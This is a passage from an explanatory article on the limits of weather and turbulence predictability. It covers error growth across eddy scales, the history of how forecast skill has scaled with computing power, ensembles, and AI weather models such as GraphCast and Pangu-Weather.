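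| Finest eddies known | Compute, relative to the first row | Horizon for a 1 km eddy | Shortfall from the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 1 | 780 s | 214 s |
| 10 m | 10,000 | 948 s | 46 s |
| 1 m | 100 million | 984 s | 10 s |
| 10 cm | 1 trillion | 992 s | 2 s |

The shortfall follows a simple law. It equals the time randomness needs to climb to the grid spacing $h$, so it is proportional to $h^{2/3}$. Compute $C$ is proportional to $h^{-4}$, which makes $h$ proportional to $C^{-1/4}$. Therefore

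$$T_{\text{limit}} - T \;\propto\; h^{2/3} \;\propto\; \left(C^{-1/4}\right)^{2/3} = C^{-1/6}.$$

Halving the shortfall takes 64 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as much. A grid fine enough for the half-millimetre eddies would need about $10^{21}$ times the compute of the 100 m grid but would lengthen the forecast by three and a half minutes. These figures assume measurements as fine as the grid, which would take an enormous number of sensors.

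In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold cut in the error adds the same amount of time to the forecast horizon, however small the error already is. In turbulence the gains shrink. The first refinement in the table adds 168 seconds, the second 36 and the third 8. A forecaster who wants a longer horizon does better to forecast larger features. Within the cascade, eddies eight times as large stay predictable four times as long, without extra computing.

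The measurements don't have to be very accurate either. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, revive a result of Lorenz's that later writers often overlooked: in this kind of turbulence, small initial errors of the same absolute size shorten the forecast horizon about equally, whether they are in large eddies or small ones. Eddies 1 m across move at about 0.34 m/s, a tenth of the speed of the 1 km eddies. So a 10% error in the speed of the large eddies should do about as much harm as knowing nothing about everything smaller than a metre. Either would shorten the 994-second horizon by about ten seconds.

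### Fast chaos in small eddies, slow errors in large ones

In *Chaos and predictability of homogeneous-isotropic turbulence*, Boffetta and Musacchio (2017) used the full Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion to study how errors grow. They simulated turbulence in a cubic box, on grids of 128 to 1,024 points a side, at Reynolds numbers from about 430 to 8,200. They copied a turbulent flow, added random noise to the copy at about a ten-thousandth of the flow's strength, and ran the two side by side. At the highest Reynolds number, they averaged the results of ten such pairs.

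At first the difference between the two flows grew exponentially, mostly in the smallest eddies. It grew faster in more turbulent flows. The Lyapunov exponent, measured against the lifetime of the largest eddies, rose as the Reynolds number to the power 0.64. It rose sixfold from the least turbulent flow to the most turbulent, although the largest eddies kept roughly the same size and speed.

David Ruelle argued in 1979 that the Lyapunov time should be proportional to the turnover time of the smallest eddies, in which case the Lyapunov exponent would rise only as the Reynolds number to the power 0.5. Mohan, Fitzsimmons and Moser ran eight simulations for *Scaling of Lyapunov Exponents in Homogeneous Isotropic Turbulence* (2017) and also found a faster rise. They confirmed that the instability acts on the smallest eddies, at many places at once. Clark and colleagues mention several possible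 explanations for the departures from Ruelle's prediction, including Reynolds numbers that are still too low, systematic errors, and a mechanism with its own time scale. *Eulerian-Lagrangian scaling of the Lyapunov exponent in homogeneous turbulence* (2025) still calls estimating this exponent from a system's parameters a challenging question.

The exact power matters little for the large eddies. Once the error had saturated in the smallest eddies in Boffetta and Musacchio's simulations, its total energy stopped growing exponentially and grew linearly, at a rate of about $0.45\,\varepsilon$. In the most turbulent flow, an error growing at that rate would need about 16 of the simulation's time units to reach the full energy of the flow, compared with fewer than four at the initial exponential rate.

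A single Lyapunov exponent can't describe both stages. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, therefore introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate of an error of a given size. To measure it, one records the average time $T_r$ that an error of size $\delta$ takes to grow by some factor $r$, such as 2, and calculates

$$\Lambda(\delta) = \frac{\ln r}{T_r(\delta)}.$$

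For very small errors this equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. For larger ones, Lorenz's picture predicts its value. An error $\delta$ in the velocity is as large as the speed of eddies of some size $\ell$, so that $\delta = (\varepsilon\ell)^{1/3}$, and it grows at about the rate at which those eddies turn over. Their turnover time can also be written as $\delta^2/\varepsilon$, so

$$\Lambda(\delta) \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta^2}.$$

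The predicted growth rate of an error of size $\delta$ is proportional to $\delta^{-2}$, so an error ten times as large grows at a hundredth of the rate. Real turbulence is intermittent, meaning that its most violent motion comes in bursts. Aurell and colleagues showed that these bursts leave the law unchanged in the standard description of intermittency. Boffetta and Musacchio then found this scaling in their simulations.

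The law leads directly to a finite horizon. If the error grows at the rate $\Lambda(\delta)$, then

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \Lambda(\delta)\,\delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^2 \approx \delta_0^2 + 2\varepsilon t.$$

The square of a velocity error is proportional to its energy, which is why the energy rises steadily with time. The error reaches a tolerance $\Delta$ after

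$$T \approx \frac{\Delta^2 - \delta_0^2}{2\varepsilon}.$$

As the initial error $\delta_0$ shrinks to zero, $T$ approaches a finite limit, $\Delta^2/2\varepsilon$. In the formula for simple chaos, $T$ has no upper limit because $\delta_0$ appears inside a logarithm.

The simulations also show why rapid error growth in small eddies doesn't spoil forecasts of large ones. For large errors, the measured growth rate was the same at different Reynolds numbers, even though the Lyapunov exponents differed. The Lyapunov exponent determines how fast a tiny error spreads through the smallest eddies. After that, the error spreads to each larger size of eddy only as fast as eddies of that size turn over. In the boundary layer, 1 km eddies remain predictable for many minutes, even though the Lyapunov time is 0.02 seconds. If the formula for simple chaos applied, an error of one part in a million would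 ruin the whole forecast in about 0.3 seconds.

The horizon in minutes depends on how one defines the size of an eddy. Boffetta and Musacchio found the same two-thirds power as the shell model. If the size is a full wavelength of the motion, their measurement amounts to 3.5 turnover times, almost exactly the shell model's figure. But Bandak and colleagues define size as a wavelength divided by $2\pi$. With that definition, the full equations give 12 turnover times, or nearly an hour for a 1 km eddy, so the horizons in the table could be about 3.5 times too short. The ratios between them and the power of −1/6 would stay the same.

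### Which flows have a finite limit

Lorenz's series converges only if smaller eddies turn over fast enough. That depends on how much energy they hold, which physicists describe with an energy spectrum $E(k)$, where the wavenumber $k$ is larger for smaller eddies. In Kolmogorov's theory, $E(k)$ is proportional to $k^{-5/3}$. A steeper spectrum, such as $k^{-3}$, leaves less energy in the small eddies, so they turn over more slowly.

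*Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the general rule. An error takes a time of about $k^{-3/2}E(k)^{-1/2}$ to spread from one band of eddies to the next larger one. If the spectrum $E(k)$ is proportional to $k^{-p}$, this time is proportional to $k^{(p-3)/2}$. The steps therefore get shorter for smaller eddies when $p$ is less than 3, and the total time is finite, whereas at $p = 3$ every step takes equally long and the total grows without limit. By the same reasoning as before, when the limit is finite, the forecast horizon's shortfall from it is proportional to compute to the power $-(3-p)/8$.

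| Spectrum | Length of a step when eddies are half the size | Forecast horizon | Effect of more compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $k^{-5/3}$ | 0.63 times | finite | shortfall shrinks as $C^{-1/6}$ |
| $k^{-7/3}$ | 0.79 times | finite | shortfall shrinks as $C^{-1/12}$ |
| $k^{-3}$ | unchanged | no limit | each 16-fold increase adds the same time |

With the $k^{-3}$ spectrum, the horizon grows with the logarithm of compute, as it does for a grid-based forecast of a simple chaotic system.

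The rule also resolves an objection to Lorenz's paper. He used equations for two-dimensional flow, which naturally produce a $k^{-3}$ spectrum, but combined them with a $k^{-5/3}$ spectrum. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) redid the calculation with equations that suit the shallower spectrum. They found that predictability was limited for $k^{-5/3}$ and unlimited for $k^{-3}$. The slope of the spectrum mattered much more than the choice of equations.

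The borderline is less clear. When Leung and colleagues repeated Lorenz's calculation for $k^{-3}$, the steps shortened by about 3% with each halving, just enough for a finite sum. In five pairs of direct simulations, they shortened by about 15%. Those simulations covered only a modest range of sizes, but they suggest that a spectrum has to be somewhat steeper than $k^{-3}$ before the limit disappears. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) departs further from Lorenz, arguing that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among very many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

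The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. According to Durran and Weyn (2016), the slope is shallow only at wavelengths below about 400 km. At longer wavelengths, the slope is close to −3 and errors spread more slowly. In a doctoral thesis, Leung found that the steep range dampens the fast growth of errors at wavelengths just below it, so that fast growth may not appear until global weather models resolve features a few kilometres across.

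Errors in real forecasts don't always spread from small eddies to large ones. *Upscale versus “Up-Amplitude” Growth of Forecast Error Spectra* (Rotunno, 2022) describes a high-resolution global model in which errors near the equator grew as fast at large scales as at small ones, before the small scales had saturated. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest initial errors were at the longest wavelengths, so forecasts like these may often fail because of mistakes about the large scales. If forecasters removed those mistakes, the limit set by Lorenz's cascade would remain.

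### Molecules as a source of error

Even perfect instruments would leave one source of error, the random motion of air molecules, which constantly jostles the smallest eddies. This thermal noise looks negligible. When Bandak and colleagues wrote the equations of motion in units suited to the largest eddies, the noise term had a strength of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

The researchers wanted to know whether thermal noise could still randomize the large eddies. Simulations of the full equations with thermal noise reach Reynolds numbers of only about 500, far too low to settle the question, so they used a shell model. It has one equation for each size of eddy, with each size half the one before, and each eddy interacts only with its near neighbours in size. They started many runs from exactly the same state and gave each run different thermal noise.

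Randomness appeared first in the smallest eddies and then spread steadily to larger ones. Under the fitted formula, it would reach eddies of about 1.3 m after 12 seconds, 11 m after 49 seconds and 86 m after 194 seconds. At the eddy size Bandak and colleagues examined most closely, the runs differed from one another by 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the noise could have caused directly. Control runs without noise always gave the same outcome.

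As the Reynolds number rose and the noise and viscosity became negligible for the large eddies, the runs stayed spread out, and their distribution approached the same fixed shape for two different kinds of noise. This is called spontaneous stochasticity. In the limit, a deterministic equation still has a range of outcomes because its solution is no longer unique. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict the probabilities of different flows even when they cannot predict the flow itself.

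Noise below a certain threshold would not have this effect. Bandak and colleagues estimate that threshold at about $e^{-\sqrt{Re}}$, where $Re$ is the Reynolds number. In the boundary layer it is around one part in $10^{6600}$, and thermal noise far exceeds that.

The weak point is the shell model, which ignores how eddies are arranged in space. Bandak and colleagues say that their findings still need to be confirmed for the full equations. Boffetta and Musacchio's simulations partly support the theory, because errors spread from small eddies to large ones at the predicted pace. However, the simulations did not include thermal noise, and their Reynolds numbers were tens of thousands of times lower than the boundary layer's.

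Some meteorologists doubt that disturbances from such small scales survive. In *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 exchange of letters in Physics Today, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argued that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because viscosity dominates at that scale and damps the disturbance. Palmer replied that their model is plausible but heuristic, and pointed to the work on thermal noise. The shell model does include viscosity, and the randomness still spread to larger scales. But the model adds new noise at every moment, whereas a butterfly's flap is a single brief disturbance, so the result does not show that any single flap matters.

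### How strict the limit is

No one has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations have a strict limit in three dimensions. Palmer explains that the question is related to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which asks whether these equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

A proof for two-dimensional flow seems to contradict Lorenz. Olga Ladyzhenskaya showed that the error at a later time $T$ is at most some number $L(T)$ times the initial error, so a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length, whatever the spectrum. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by looking at $L(T)$. If the spectrum is shallower than $k^{-3}$, $L(T)$ keeps rising as a model includes smaller eddies, until the model reaches the scale at which viscosity dominates. Practical models never get that far, so their horizon behaves as Lorenz described.

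By Bandak and colleagues' rough estimate, viscosity has a similar effect in three dimensions. No smaller eddies are faster than the half-millimetre ones, so errors at that scale grow at a constant exponential rate, and each extra digit of precision again adds the same amount of time, about 0.04 seconds. The estimated horizon is the time for the initial error to take over the smallest eddies, about 0.15 seconds for thermal noise, plus the time for randomness to climb the cascade, 994 seconds for a 1 km eddy. Doubling the horizon would therefore take more than 20,000 extra digits, but Liao and Wang estimate that air can supply only about 20.

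## Weather forecasts: what better observations and more computing have bought

Lorenz's cascade and the shell model describe idealised flows. Weather services have decades of daily forecasts for the real atmosphere, which they made with ever larger computers and checked against what happened.

### From observations to a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the present weather and solves the equations for air, heat and moisture step by step. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how ECMWF did this at the time.

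The raw material was about ten million observations a day, from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These leave large gaps, and most satellites measure radiation, not temperature or wind. Data assimilation fills the gaps with the help of the previous forecast. Suppose that forecast gives 10°C for some place, with a typical error of 1°C, while a thermometer there reads 12°C. The thermometer's typical error is 2°C, because it samples one spot and the forecast describes an average over many kilometres. The best estimate $x$ minimises the sum of the two squared misfits, each divided by the square of its typical error:

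$$J(x) = \frac{(x-10)^2}{1^2} + \frac{(x-12)^2}{2^2}.$$

The minimum is at 10.4°C, with a typical error of about 0.9°C, which is smaller than either error alone.

In 1997 ECMWF began to do this for the whole atmosphere over a window of several hours, with a method called 4D-Var. Written as if the state were a single number, 4D-Var looks for the starting state $x_0$ that minimises

$$J(x_0) = \frac{(x_0-x_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2} + \sum_i \frac{\big(y_i - h_i(\varphi_{t_i}(x_0))\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

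Here $x_b$ is the previous forecast and $y_i$ is an observation made at time $t_i$. The model $\varphi$ carries the starting state forward to that time, and $h_i$ converts the result into what the instrument would read, such as the radiation reaching a satellite. The $\sigma$'s are typical errors. In 2015 the search took about 100 passes of the model over a 12-hour window and about ten million calculations of satellite readings. Because $\varphi$ appears in the formula, a better model also gives a better starting state.

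The forecast then ran on a grid with 16 km spacing, which divided the atmosphere into two million columns. The model advanced ten minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps. It represented anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud, with a parameterization, a formula for its average effect on the cell. ECMWF also ran an ensemble of 50 forecasts on a coarser grid of 30 to 60 km, each with small changes to its starting state and physics. The computer did all this twice a day, in about two and a half hours each time.

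### The cost of a finer grid

As in other fluid simulations, halving the grid spacing takes about 16 times as much computation if modellers also halve the vertical spacing and the time step. The time step has to shrink because the calculation becomes inaccurate or unstable if air or waves cross much more than one cell per step. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a factor of eight, which covers the three dimensions of space but leaves out the time step.

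ECMWF refined its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, a factor of 23. If the vertical levels and time steps had become finer in the same proportion, the computation required would have risen about 300,000-fold. Bauer and colleagues estimate that computing power in weather forecasting has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, which comes to roughly 25 million-fold over 37 years. So at least a factor of 80 went to ensembles, data assimilation and more detailed physics.

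Many forecasters want a global model with a 1 km grid, which could simulate large storm clouds directly. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take 2,000 times as much computing power. Bauer and colleagues were unsure whether such a grid would remove the uncertainty about convection (the rising of warm, moist air), since small plumes are narrower than a kilometre.

### A day per decade

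Meteorologists commonly score forecasts of the large-scale flow using the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its sea-level value. They subtract the normal height for the place and season from both the forecast and the outcome, then calculate how well the two sets of departures match. This score, the anomaly correlation, is 100% for a perfect forecast and near zero for a worthless one. Bauer and colleagues count anything above 60% as useful and above 80% as highly accurate.

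By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade. In 2015, a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. ThatsMaths' *Joining Forces to Improve Weather Forecasts* (2024) gives a similar rate over a longer period, with seven-day forecasts now about as accurate as five-day forecasts were in 2000 and three-day forecasts were in 1980.

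Computing power grew about a hundredfold per decade over most of that period, so each tenfold increase came with about half a day of extra forecast range, and each doubling with about three and a half hours. More computing power alone probably added less than that, since satellites and forecasting methods improved at the same time.

The newest figures don't settle whether the trend of one day per decade has continued. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) tracks the lead time at which the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's main forecast falls below 80%. It reports no clear recent improvement, which it attributes partly to variation within and between years and partly to slower progress in single forecasts than in ensembles. A gain of one day per decade is less than two and a half hours a year, so it could easily fail to show in a year or two of data. Other scores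 did improve. The error of six-day forecasts reached its lowest value in both hemispheres, and according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, 2025 brought the largest gain in skill in over a decade.

### Computing power and temperature errors

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the effect of computing power more directly by comparing the power of the computers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) with the errors in its temperature forecasts. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

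With $C$ as NOAA's computing power in billions of operations per second, the fitted line for three-day forecasts is

$$\text{error} = 5.00 - 0.33\,\log_{10} C \quad (\text{in °F}).$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a drop of about a third of a degree in temperature forecast error. The drop is nearly the same for every lead time from three to seven days, ranging from 0.30 to 0.36 degrees.

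The fits also give an estimate of how much lead time extra computing adds. At a million billion operations per second, about the level of 2017, the fitted error is 3.0°F for day three and 5.0°F for day seven, so each further day ahead adds about half a degree. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about two thirds of a day of lead time at the same error. NOAA's computing power grew by 48% a year, or about fiftyfold per decade, which implies a gain of 1.1 days per decade. That is close to the recorded gain for the 500 hPa height, although the two calculations use different weather variables and different countries' computers.

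The logarithm of NOAA's computing power accounts for 73% to 94% of the variation in forecast errors, depending on the lead time. This is not strong evidence that compute caused the improvement, because computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellites or data assimilation, would fit the errors nearly as well.

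Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on how NOAA tests proposed upgrades. NOAA lets a calculation run longer than the daily schedule allows, checks whether the forecast improves, and uses the results to justify buying a bigger machine. Such tests show that more computing helps, but not that it produced most of the historical gain. Another weakness is that the computing figures measure the capacity of NOAA's whole system, not the operations used for a given forecast. Thompson and colleagues argue that the two should rise together because the time allowed for a forecast has hardly changed.

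The fitted line is also unreliable for predicting future improvement. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the same data, with the three-day error proportional to $C^{-0.0355}$. It fits almost as well, accounting for 92% of the variation against 94% for the straight line. But halving today's three-day error would take about 35,000 times as much compute according to the straight line, and about 300 million times as much according to the power law. Neither formula includes an intrinsic limit, and we can't locate that limit using data from forecasts that fall well short of it.

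### Better starting states or better models

Bauer and colleagues say it is difficult to divide the credit for better forecasts among models, assimilation methods and observations. A more accurate model agrees better with the observations, so the assimilation can use more of them, which improves the forecast. Some comparisons do hold one of these three factors roughly constant.

Comparing the two hemispheres helps separate the effect of better observations from that of more computing. The southern hemisphere is mostly ocean, with few weather stations or balloons, and its forecasts used to be clearly worse. After 1999 the scores of the two hemispheres converged. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to satellite data, which new assimilation methods could finally use. The same model on the same computer produced the forecasts for both hemispheres, so a better starting state is the most likely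 reason the south caught up. More computing also helped, because 4D-Var, one of the new assimilation methods, requires a lot of it.

A change in ECMWF's reforecasts isolates the effect of the starting state more cleanly. A reforecast is a forecast for a past date made with the current model. Haiden and colleagues report that the skill of reforecasts of northern temperatures three weeks ahead rose from 2005 to 2012 and then stalled. It jumped in 2020–21, mainly because ECMWF began to start the reforecasts from ERA5, a newer reanalysis that gave a better estimate of the first day's weather.

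Bauer and colleagues examined a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that went badly wrong over Europe. They traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind observations are scarce. When they reran the forecast while keeping that region close to the observed weather, the error over Europe fell by about half. Better measurements on the first day alone would have reduced the error by less, because correcting the region throughout the run also removed the model's own errors there.

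Models and methods have improved as well. ERA5 uses the same model and assimilation method for all years, so forecasts started from it are a benchmark that doesn't change with each upgrade. ECMWF's operational forecasts have beaten this benchmark by a steadily growing margin since 2009. Both systems use largely the same observations, so the main explanations are finer grids, better physics and better assimilation.

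The upgrade behind the good results of 2025 used extra computing to refine the grids for the ensemble of assimilation runs, which estimates how uncertain the starting state is. The main forecast's grid stayed at 9 km. ECMWF also began feeding daytime and night-time temperatures from ground stations into its 4D-Var system, and improved its treatment of land surfaces and model uncertainty. For northern winter temperatures near the ground, the ensemble forecast's score improved by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead.

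These comparisons don't show exactly how much each factor contributed, but they suggest that a large part of the progress came from knowing the current state of the atmosphere better, and that compute contributed partly by extracting more from the measurements. There is more to extract, since Bauer and colleagues say that each global forecast used only 5% to 10% of the available satellite data, although that fraction held most of the useful information. They also say that missing observations limit forecasts, above all missing measurements of wind in the tropics, which no computer can replace.

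### Estimates of the limit

The two-week limit often quoted in textbooks goes back to Jule Charney and colleagues in 1966, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). Errors doubled every five days in one of the first global models, and extrapolation gave a limit of about two weeks.

The fourteen-day figure was not an intrinsic limit in the strict sense. An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in fourteen days, so the figure is consistent with a starting error of about a seventh of the normal variation in the weather. If errors kept doubling at that rate, halving the starting error would always have added another five days to the forecast range.

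Later work suggests that small errors grow faster than this. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study in which Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's initial-condition error tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. A tenfold cut equals 3.3 doublings. If errors doubled every five days, it would add more than 16 days, which is longer than the whole forecast Zhang and colleagues expected. If useful forecasts now reach about ten days, the gain is only five days, which implies that errors in that range double about every day and a half on average. At the historical rate of improvement, forecasters would take half a century to gain the same five days.

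Researchers use twin experiments to estimate the intrinsic limit. They apply Lorenz's method of paired runs to a full weather model, treating the model as free of error, and record when the two runs differ as much as two unrelated states of the weather. Vonich and Hakim summarise experiments by Falko Judt in 2018 and 2020 and by Tobias Selz in 2019, which used grids fine enough to represent storm clouds directly. The difference between runs levelled off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

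These experiments measure how predictable the model is, and the real atmosphere may differ. A model that is too smooth at small scales would let errors grow too slowly, making the limit appear later than it is. If the estimates of 15 days from a reduced starting error and 17 days from nearly identical starting states are both right, the first tenfold improvement in the starting state would bring mid-latitude forecasts most of the way to the limit, and all further improvements together would add about two days. Turbulence theory predicts that the gains should shrink in this way.

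The limit also depends on the size of what is being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and changes between them, and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation. In 2012, ECMWF's forecasts showed Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead, but forecasters cannot predict where a single thundercloud will be that far in advance.

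Definitions account for some of the remaining disagreement. Suppose forecast and outcome both vary around the normal value with variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation is $\rho$. The average squared error of the forecast is then

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Someone who always predicts the normal value has an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. A single forecast does worse than this, and so passes its horizon, when $\rho$ drops below 0.5. That happens slightly later than the drop below 60%, the usual threshold for a useful forecast. Even at a correlation of 0.3, a forecaster can do slightly better than the normal value by shrinking the predicted departure from normal to 30% of its size, which lowers the average squared error to $0.91\,\sigma^2$.

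The average of an ensemble does this shrinking automatically, because features on which the members disagree cancel out. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate by Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher that ensembles stay skilful for up to about 23 days. This is consistent with the 17 days from twin experiments, because the two kinds of study use different models and thresholds, and a curve that levels off gradually has no sharp end. In their work with an AI weather model, Vonich and Hakim define the limit differently, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error.

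### What remains predictable

A weather ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions, can remain useful after single forecasts have failed. If 15 of 50 members produce rain over a town on Saturday, the forecaster can announce a 30% chance. For such probabilities to be reliable, the members must differ from one another by about as much as the forecast typically differs from the outcome. Haiden and colleagues found a very good match for the 500 hPa height in winter 2024–25, but the members differed somewhat too little in temperature at about 1.5 km. As the lead time grows, the probabilities approach the long-run frequencies, and the ensemble then passes its forecast horizon too.

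Slower parts of the climate system make some useful forecasts possible further ahead. The ocean changes over months and alters the odds of different kinds of weather above it. The best-known examples are El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cool counterpart, La Niña. Bauer and colleagues say forecasters can predict the associated sea temperatures three to four months ahead. In 2024 ECMWF correctly forecast the change from El Niño to La Niña, though it initially predicted that the sea would cool faster than it did.

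Forecasts of hurricane seasons show how useful such a signal can be. On 1 May 2024, with La Niña approaching and the Atlantic unusually warm, ECMWF's seasonal model predicted 23 named Atlantic storms, give or take 4. The season had 18, compared with an average of about 13. The model correctly predicted an active season but overestimated how active it would be. It predicted that an index of the storms' combined energy would be about 100% above average, but the index was only about 20% above.

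Seasons are harder to predict without a strong El Niño or La Niña in the Pacific. Haiden and colleagues judge the forecast of temperature patterns for the winter of 2024–25 not particularly skilful. The skill of seasonal forecasts is generally high in the tropics and mostly low over Europe, where they did not indicate how extreme the June 2025 heat would be in the south. Forecasting a few weeks ahead is also hard. ECMWF reports some progress at two weeks and less in weeks three and four.

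Climate projections can extend further than weather forecasts because they have a different aim. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that they estimate how the statistics of the weather change when greenhouse gases, aerosols or land use change. A projection for the 2080s doesn't predict the weather on any particular day. Errors in estimates of today's weather hardly affect it, so chaos does not rule it out, but errors in the model's response to greenhouse gases affect it directly. Forecasters can't check that response daily, as they check temperature forecasts, because the conditions it describes have not yet occurred.

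### What more ensemble members buy

Past the horizon of a single forecast, compute can pay for more members. If the true probability of an event is $p$, an ensemble of $N$ independent members gives an estimate with a typical sampling error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The error falls as one over the square root of the number of members, $N$, so halving it takes four times as many members, and one more decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many. The error of the ensemble's average falls in the same way.

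A less noisy average doesn't make the outcome itself much more predictable. Suppose that 10% of the variation in a season's temperature comes from a predictable signal, such as the state of the ocean, and the rest is chaotic. The real season is a single draw and has its own chaotic part. If the model reproduces the signal perfectly, a share $s$ of the variance is predictable, and the correlation between the average of $N$ members and the outcome is

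$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s + (1-s)/N}}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, this gives:

| Members | Sampling error of a 20% probability | Correlation of the average with the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 points | 0.10 |
| 10 | 13 points | 0.23 |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.29 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.31 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.32 |

Increasing the ensemble from one member to 50 nearly triples the correlation, to 0.29, but adding any number of further members could raise it only to 0.32. Very large ensembles are more useful for rare events. An event with a probability of 1% will often not appear in any of 50 members, but it will appear in about 50 of 5,000.

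ECMWF makes this trade by using a coarser grid for its longer forecasts. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, lists a 9 km grid for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Forecasts for the next six weeks use 101 members and those for the next seven months use 51, both on a 36 km grid. With the same vertical levels, a member on the coarser grid has a sixteenth of the columns and needs about a quarter of the time steps, so 64 such members take about as much computing as one on the 9 km grid. In 2023 ECMWF doubled the six-week ensemble from 50 perturbed members to 100, which cuts the sampling error by 29%.

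Adding ensemble members does not reduce model error, which made even the 1,024-member fish-pond ensemble misleading. If a weather model consistently predicts rain too often, forecasters can use its past forecasts to correct part of the bias, which is one reason ECMWF runs its seasonal model for decades of past dates. They have no past cases to use for correcting projections of the climate of the 2080s.

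## AI weather models and the claim of skill beyond two weeks

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours. Most contain no equations of motion. In the past few years they have caught up with physics-based forecasts while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Two researchers have used one to argue that large-scale weather is predictable for about a month, roughly twice the usual estimate.

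### Learning from past weather

The training data usually come from about 40 years of reanalysis, such as ECMWF's ERA5. Write $x(t)$ for the state of the atmosphere in the reanalysis at time $t$, and $\Delta t$ for the model's time step, often 6 to 24 hours. The network $N_\theta$ has millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, written together as $\theta$. Training searches for parameters that make

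$$x(t+\Delta t) \approx N_\theta(x(t))$$

as accurate as possible over the whole record. The computer takes the weather on some past date, applies the network, compares the result with the reanalysis one step later, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for a great many dates. To make a forecast, it starts from today's weather and feeds each output back in as the next input.

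The small version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters. It represents wind, temperature, humidity and a few other quantities at 13 levels on a one-degree grid. It calculates the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

Forty years of data would once have seemed far too little. Lorenz and others had considered forecasting by searching the records for a day that closely resembled today. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this method would need about $10^{30}$ years of records. A neural network fits a smooth rule to all the days at once, so it doesn't need a near-identical day. It can also apply what it has learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another.

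A network trained to minimize squared error learns to blur whatever it can't predict. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A forecast of a full storm at A has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong (1 for the false alarm and 1 for the miss), so 1 on average. A forecast of a half-strength storm at both towns has an error of 0.5 in either case. Newer models such as GenCast avoid much of this blurring by producing an ensemble of sharp forecasts.

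### A similar range at a much lower price

Once trained, AI models can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based models, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). The ratio depends heavily on the physics-based model's grid. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ICON, a German physics-based model, on ordinary processors. Each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). ICON took 2,900 on a 20 km grid, which is similar to Pangu-Weather's, and 1.3 million on a 2.5 km grid. ICON therefore needed about 180 times as much computing time as Pangu-Weather on the coarser grid and 81,000 times as much on the finer one.

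Much of the reduction in computation comes from AI models' longer time steps. The 20 km version of ICON, a physics-based model, advances 36 seconds at a time and takes 7,200 steps to forecast three days, while Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network takes three. AI models can also leave out quantities that forecasters don't need, whereas a physics-based model has to calculate everything its equations require.

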